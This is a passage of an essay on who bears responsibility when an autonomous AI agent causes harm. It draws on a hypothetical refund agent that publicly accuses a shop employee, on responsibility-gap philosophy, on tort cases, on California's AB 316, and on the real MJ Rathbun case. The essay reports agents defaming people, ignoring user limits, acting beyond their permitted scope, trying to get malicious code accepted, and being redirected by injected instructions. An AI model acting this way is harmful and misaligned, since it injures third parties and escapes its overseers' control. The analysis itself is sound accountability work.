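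1,000,000 × £1 = £1,000,000

If a confirmation step before public posts costs £200,000 to build and prevents four in five of the accusations, it avoids £800,000 of harm. Four in five is roughly the share of participants in Yan's experiment who refused the public travel post when they had to approve every action. The other figures are invented, and a full calculation would include the time users spend on prompts. Still, the developer could be careless for not adding the step even if every user acts reasonably by not checking.

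The argument is less convincing against an open-source project whose software runs on other people's computers. Its volunteers may not see how the agents behave unless someone reports a problem. They can still change the default in the next release, though users have to install it. A deployer is better placed than either the user or the volunteers, because it can compare its customers' agents and turn off public posting for all of them.

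Safer defaults would also make the user's share of responsibility clearer. If the refund agent had asked before publishing anything, and the user, after a plain warning, had turned off that check to avoid being interrupted, the developer would have a good answer to the employee's claim. The user would have made a choice about public posts, which they did not do by telling the agent to "follow up as needed."

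## Whether the agent's own choice relieves the people behind it

The user, the developer and the deployer could each tell the shop employee that the agent did it. Nobody told it to publish anything, and no person saw the accusation before it went out. They could argue that it is unfair to blame any of them for the result if the model picked the target and wrote the words.

### The responsibility gap

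In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) considered machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The maker of a learning machine can't predict everything it will do, even in principle, so Matthias concluded that for some harms nobody has enough control to be responsible. Society would have to face this responsibility gap or give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic.

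In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly, and its commander didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody who can answer for such deaths, so he concluded that using the weapon would be wrong.

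Applied to run 90, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen or controlled it.
2. The model chose to accuse the employee, and no person could have foreseen or controlled that choice.
3. It makes no sense to blame the model.
4. So nobody is to blame for the accusation, or at least nobody is fully to blame.
5. This is a serious problem, because someone has suffered a wrong and nobody answers for it.

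The refund agent differs from the machines Matthias had in mind because its model needn't learn anything between runs. But the model rewrites the agent's stored instructions every four hours, so predicting run 90 on day 1 is about as hard as it would be for a machine that learns.

### Which step the critics reject

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sven Nyholm (2018) denies that the machine acts independently. He accepts that a self-driving car has limited agency. But it pursues goals that people gave it, under their supervision, so he describes the driving as a collaboration with people in charge. To find the responsible person, he asks who can start or stop the car, whose preferences it follows, and who is best placed to monitor it. For the refund agent, these questions point to both the user and the developer. The user could stop the agent, and it was pursuing the user's goal,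 but the developer understood the scheduler and could monitor it across many users. Nyholm's reply works less well for case D, where the agent adopts a goal nobody gave it, although somebody can still switch it off.

Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, objects to treating responsibility as a single thing that disappears when control does. We can judge what an act reveals about a person, ask them to explain it, or penalize them, and each response has its own conditions. A user who couldn't have foreseen the accusation might not deserve a penalty but would still owe the employee an explanation and a correction. Tigard also thinks some of these practices can extend to machines, but that seems less useful here because correcting the agent doesn't help the employee.

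In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that there are four responsibility gaps and that they can be avoided. The gaps concern blame for harm, a person's duty to explain their conduct, officials' duty to answer to the public, and the duty to prevent future harm. To close them, they want systems to respond to relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved in designing or using a system to understand both its abilities and their own responsibility for it. The refund user probably didn't understand what the scheduler could do, and the advice company that supplied the agent may not have checked.

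In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) argues that it is unclear when responsibility gaps occur and why they would matter if they did. He is not convinced that they have bad consequences or that they make autonomous weapons unjust. He may be right about compensation, since an insurer can pay for lost earnings without blaming anyone. But someone who is falsely accused also needs a retraction, and somebody has to have the duty to make it.

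The weakest step seems to be the claim that no person could have foreseen or controlled the model's choice. No one could have foreseen or controlled the exact post, but that is much less true of the kind of harm. We blame people who let a dog roam when it bites someone, even if they couldn't have known whom it would bite. In the refund example, a company that knew its agents could publish under a user's name had good reason to expect that some posts would be false.

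Suppose everyone had taken sensible care. The user had restricted the agent to the shop and the developer had blocked public posts in code, but the agent had got around the block through a flaw that competent testers had missed. Perhaps nobody would then deserve blame, because the people had acted well. The model's choice would not have relieved them if they had been careless.

The gap is probably wider in criminal law than in civil law, where claims often require only carelessness. Live Science points out that AI systems aren't legal persons and that criminal liability commonly depends on knowledge and intent. A user who never saw the post had neither.

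### When a later act breaks the chain

The law has a similar doctrine for people. If one person carelessly creates a danger and another then makes use of it, the later act can be an intervening cause that frees the first person from liability. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed human act normally has this effect.

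*Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910) is a classic American example. A railroad's tank car derailed and leaked gasoline, and a man named Duerr struck a match, causing an explosion. He said he was lighting a cigar, but other evidence suggested that he meant to start a fire. The Kentucky court held that the railroad could be liable if Duerr had been careless, because it was foreseeable that someone would strike a match, but not if he had acted maliciously. Modern courts rely less on this distinction and often ask whether the later act was part of the risk that made the original conduct careless.

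The older rule fits an agent's decision well only if the decision is both free and unforeseeable, and "free" describes it poorly. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), a man threw a lit firework into an English market. Two stallholders or bystanders in turn threw it away to protect themselves and the goods, and it exploded in the claimant's face. The court held the original thrower liable, and one judge reasoned that those who passed it on had not acted as free agents. The refund agent's ninety instructions form a longer chain, but the nature of the steps matters more in law than their number.

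*Agents of Chaos* offers some technical evidence against treating agents as responsible decision-makers. The study places its agents at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. They could carry out tasks such as sending email, but couldn't reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence and they should hand it back to their owner. A person with that limitation would need supervision, and so would be poorly suited to take over a supervisor's responsibility.

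Even if a court treated the agent like a person, that would probably not help the user or the company much. The closest human comparison is an employee, and employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. That rule may well cover an employee who defames someone while chasing a refund. The defendants would have to argue that the agent was an independent stranger, which is hard to reconcile with their having set it to work.

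People who fail to supervise others can be liable for harm those others freely choose to cause. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise escaped while the officers in charge were in bed, and damaged a yacht. The British government argued that it couldn't be liable for what the boys chose to do. The House of Lords disagreed because such damage could be expected if nobody watched them. A developer who lets an agent run while its user sleeps is in a somewhat similar position, at least for harms that tests have already revealed.

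Unforeseeability is the stronger part of the defence. An extraordinary natural event can break a chain of causation without choosing anything, so the defendants needn't show that the agent is a person. They could argue that a public accusation was as unlikely as a lightning strike. That may be fair for the user on day 1, but it is less convincing for a developer in late 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Live Science. In one of the worst cases, an agent tried to manipulate a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. These were tests of hacking ability, and some tasks were impossible as configured, so the rate for ordinary errands is surely much lower. But the institute also found that some agents went outside their permitted scope when they hit an obstacle, and agents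 on ordinary errands hit obstacles too, such as an unanswered email.

A person could still break the chain of causation in run 90. An outsider with a grudge might email the refund agent a hidden instruction to accuse the employee, which would be a free and deliberate human act. Even then, a developer that knew about such attacks and did nothing might remain liable, because guarding against them was part of its job.

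### California's rule

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred the simplest form of the defence that an AI agent acted on its own. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

This wording covers everyone behind the refund agent, no matter who started the run, so the rule would also apply to case D.

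The bill doesn't make anyone liable by itself. A Senate analysis from the California Legislature (2025) starts from the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, and the employee would still have to prove a claim. Amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available. The California Civil Code preserves every other defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability. A summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, also lists evidence that other people or entities were at fault, but software wrote the summary and no editor had reviewed it.

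If the employee sued in California, the defendants' arguments might fare as follows:

| Argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| "The agent decided to publish this, so it isn't our doing" | Barred |
| "The employee lost the job for another reason" | Allowed |
| "Nobody could have foreseen a public accusation" | Allowed |
| "The user switched off our confirmation step" | Allowed |

Arguments about autonomy and foreseeability are hard to separate. A developer could avoid the word "autonomous" and say that the agent's behaviour was so strange that no reasonable company would have expected it. Courts will have to decide when this is evidence about foreseeability and when it restates the barred autonomy defence. They could sensibly require evidence about people, such as what the company's tests showed and what it had read about similar agents, and give no weight to the mere fact that a model made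 the choice.

The rule also affects how a court divides the damages. Suppose the employee loses £10,000 and a court puts 40% of the fault on the agent. The agent has no money, so if each defendant paid only its own share, the employee would receive £6,000. A defendant might seek this result by arguing that the agent is another "entity" at fault. The argument would probably fail because it would reintroduce the barred defence.

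The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, cites cases of chatbots encouraging children to harm themselves as a reason for it. The bill wasn't written with scheduled agents in mind, but they may be a harder test of it, because the gap between what a person asked for and what the software did can grow with every run.

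### How people divide the blame

Ordinary people seem to respond to the agent's choice, even though courts and philosophers may agree that it changes little. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, varied the autonomy of a robot that people worked with. When the robot had more autonomy, participants gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and the other participants.

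People sometimes still blame the human, though. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) presented participants with accidents involving cars that a person and a machine controlled together. Participants blamed the machine less when the human driver had also made an error. If a user ignored a clear warning about the refund agent, people might likewise blame the user more than the agent.

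Blaming the machine may not reduce blame for people by the same amount. In three studies reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), participants blamed designers and users more when they thought the outcome was harmful or unfair. Those judgements had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI system. That depended instead on whether they thought it was appropriate to blame a machine at all.

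Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine*, found that people blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Self-Interest Bias*, found that people assign more responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. This bias is a good reason to be careful with an operator's account of what an agent decided.

None of these experiments tested an agent that had scheduled its own run, and some of them involved robots or cars. In Kim and Hinds, the robot's autonomy was also part of the job that participants were given to share with it. That people would react the same way to run 90 is therefore a guess, but it seems a reasonable one, because a run that starts at night without a request looks more independent than a robot doing its round.

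### People who built the agent themselves

The interviews in Feng and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge doesn't remove this tendency, since even people who had set up their own companions credited them with choices. The researchers warn that people may come to regard an outcome as the agent's decision alone, when developers, users and the model produced it together. Believing that a companion chose freely is also part of what makes the relationship meaningful, so users have a reason not to look for the human decisions behind its choices.

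Those decisions can be very specific. In dylan-heartbeat, one of the projects whose code the researchers read, a timer wakes the model after a period of silence. The model stays quiet only if it produces an explicit "no action" marker, and the software sends anything else to the user's phone. An unwanted message at 2 am may only mean that the developer made sending the default, though it might look like the agent's impulse. In Miru, application code can block a message that the model proposes. The user can't tell from the conversation which arrangement is in use.

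Feng and colleagues therefore want accountability to follow the configuration. They propose that software show which limits code enforces, which are only instructions to the model, and which behaviours are defaults. They also want developers to supply confirmation steps, read-only modes and refusals that the software stores as fixed rules. California's law on companion chatbots focuses on telling users that they are dealing with an AI, but this wouldn't achieve the same thing because the interviewees already knew that they were.

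Some participants chose not to supervise. One connected an email account so that her companion could write to human pen pals without her reading the letters, which she regarded as part of its own life. The researchers respect her reasons but argue that public posts, messages to third parties and purchases should always remain open to inspection because they affect others. The same rule seems right for the refund agent, because a user's trust in an agent does not protect a shop employee.

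Users often limited their agents too late. One woman restricted her agent to read-only access after it had changed files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. Another asked her agent to delete a forum post that had revealed her occupation. The study rests on ten interviews and on code that the researchers didn't run, so it can't establish how common such incidents are. But it does show people treating the agent as an independent partner while keeping, and using, the power to restrict it. Someone with that power can hardly claim that the agent's independence relieves them of all responsibility.

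### MJ Rathbun

The closest real case to run 90 is the attack on Scott Shambaugh, which *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database dates to 11 February 2026. An account called crabby-rathbun had proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib. The software developer Simon Willison, summarizing The Shamblog's first post, notes that the task was labeled for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and used personal information the agent had found online.

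Shambaugh later plotted the account's activity on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The Shamblog reports a continuous 59-hour stretch, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The attack appeared eight hours in, and the agent published an apology before the stretch ended.

The operator's anonymous statement, which The Shamblog quotes at length, gives a fairly detailed division of work:

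| Matter | Who settled it, by the operator's account |
|---|---|
| Recurring checks for mentions, new projects and issues | The operator ordered them, and the agent created and managed the triggers |
| Keeping a public blog | The operator, who told the agent to post often |
| Asking before replying to people | The operator, who usually answered "you respond, dont ask me" |
| Reviewing posts before publication | Nobody |
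| Attacking Shambaugh, and what to say about him | The agent |

The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably meant "did not", because the line comes between two denials, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that the operator denies initiating or reading the post.

The operator had thus asked for self-scheduling in general terms, as in case C. Outsiders don't know which trigger started the run that produced the attack, because their only activity records are from GitHub. It could have been a scheduled check for mentions, since the agent would then have found the closed proposal by itself.

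Responsibility for the agent's personality file is harder to assign. The file contained instructions to "have strong opinions" and not to stand down, and a line that apart from being an asshole or leaking private information, "Everything else is fair game". OpenClaw's default version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator didn't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech were added. Some of the text has spelling mistakes that look human, and other lines look machine-written. If the agent wrote the aggressive lines, its later behaviour came partly from its own earlier runs, as in the refund example.

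Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He cites the speed of the research and writing, the apology, and the lack of further attacks as evidence of autonomy. The evidence against it is that the operator cannot be verified, could have sent messages at any time during the 59 hours, and waited six days to come forward. Shambaugh was the target of the attack, and these are only his estimates. By his figures, there is a one in four chance that a person directed, approved or wrote the attack, in which case the agent's choice would be no excuse.

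If the statement is true, the operator still made most of the choices that mattered. They ordered the schedule and the blog, told the agent not to ask, and let it publish posts they hadn't read. They also protected themselves by running the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which kept their personal data safe, and by switching between model providers so that no single company could see everything it did. A passage from the statement on Hacker News, a discussion site, shows how they weighed the risk to others: "At worst, maintainers can close the PR [pull request] and block the account." One commenter there called this difference in caution a double standard, which is hard to dispute.

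In the operator's defence, the instructions were not malicious, and Shambaugh himself finds the personality file remarkable mainly for how ordinary it is. An attack on a maintainer was also harder to foresee in February than it would be now. This might excuse the operator's failure to predict the post, but not their response to it. Once the agent had reported the angry reactions, leaving it running and the post online was the operator's decision, and the operator told it only to "act more professional".

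In a later comment about responsibility, quoted on The Shamblog, the agent's account claimed that an operator, unlike a boss, can't retrain or dismiss a subordinate and can do little more than add a note to its instructions. This is false for someone who can switch the machine off, as Shambaugh asked this operator to do. He also considers the comment confused, because elsewhere in it the account said that the agent had deployed itself. The AI Incident Database lists both an unknown deployer and MJ Rathbun, the agent itself, as having deployed the system.

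That same week, a reporter at the news site Ars Technica covered the story with the help of an AI tool, which produced quotations Shambaugh had never written. According to The Shamblog, the reporter apologized and took responsibility, and the site retracted the article. The reporter hadn't chosen the false words, and Rathbun's operator says they didn't choose Rathbun's words either. But Ars Technica's readers knew whose article it was and whom to complain to.

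Shambaugh faced a different gap from the one Matthias described, because somebody was to blame but he couldn't find them. He wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators. Such rules would help the refund employee more than a settled theory of machine agency would, because AB 316 doesn't help a claimant who doesn't know whom to sue.

The Decoder reports that about a quarter of commenters sided with the agent against Shambaugh. This shows that an agent can make an accusation many readers find persuasive, but not who those commenters held responsible for the post.

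### Dividing responsibility for run 90

Holding everything else fixed helps show what the agent's choice changes. Suppose the user said only "follow up as needed". During setup, the software asked whether the agent could post publicly, and the user said yes with holiday photos in mind. The software never asked again before a post, and the series of runs had no end date. Nothing looked wrong before run 89. The first row of the table below describes this case, and each other row changes one fact.

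The employee's loss is £10,000. The shares are rough judgements about carelessness, not predictions of what a court would award. "Makers" means the model's developer, the software project and the deployer together.

| Variant | User | Makers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits given | £3,000 | £7,000 | The user allowed posting for another purpose, but the makers let an agent accuse a named person without asking |
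| The user wrote "write only to the shop", and the agent ignored it | £1,000 | £9,000 | The user took a sensible precaution, and no code enforced it |
| The software allowed public posts by default and never asked the user | £500 | £9,500 | The user made no decision about posting |
| Reports from run 80 onwards showed threats, and the user didn't read them | £5,000 | £5,000 | The user had a chance to stop the agent, but the makers had still left the post unguarded |

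The agent gets no share in any row, because a share for the agent would reduce the employee's compensation. Its choice does affect the human shares, mostly because it bears on what the user and the makers could have foreseen. If the agent had done something far stranger than accusing an employee, both the user and the makers would have a better defence, and the employee might recover less than £10,000.

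The agent's disobedience in the second row relieves the user of most of the blame, but the user keeps some for having granted the permission to post. It doesn't relieve the makers. How they share the £9,000 depends on where the limit failed. If the words "write only to the shop" were still in the model's input at run 90, the model's developer is more responsible. If they had dropped out during ninety rewrites, the responsibility lies more with whoever designed the scheduler to pass on the model's version instead of the user's. In either case, the deployer could have prevented the failure by blocking public posts in code.

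The user's share in the last row depends the most on the details. A user who dismissed an alert headed "Your agent has threatened the shop" should probably bear more than half. If the threat was in the fourth paragraph of the eightieth report about an empty mailbox, the user's share should be much closer to the £3,000 in the first row, because the makers designed reports that few people would still be reading by then.
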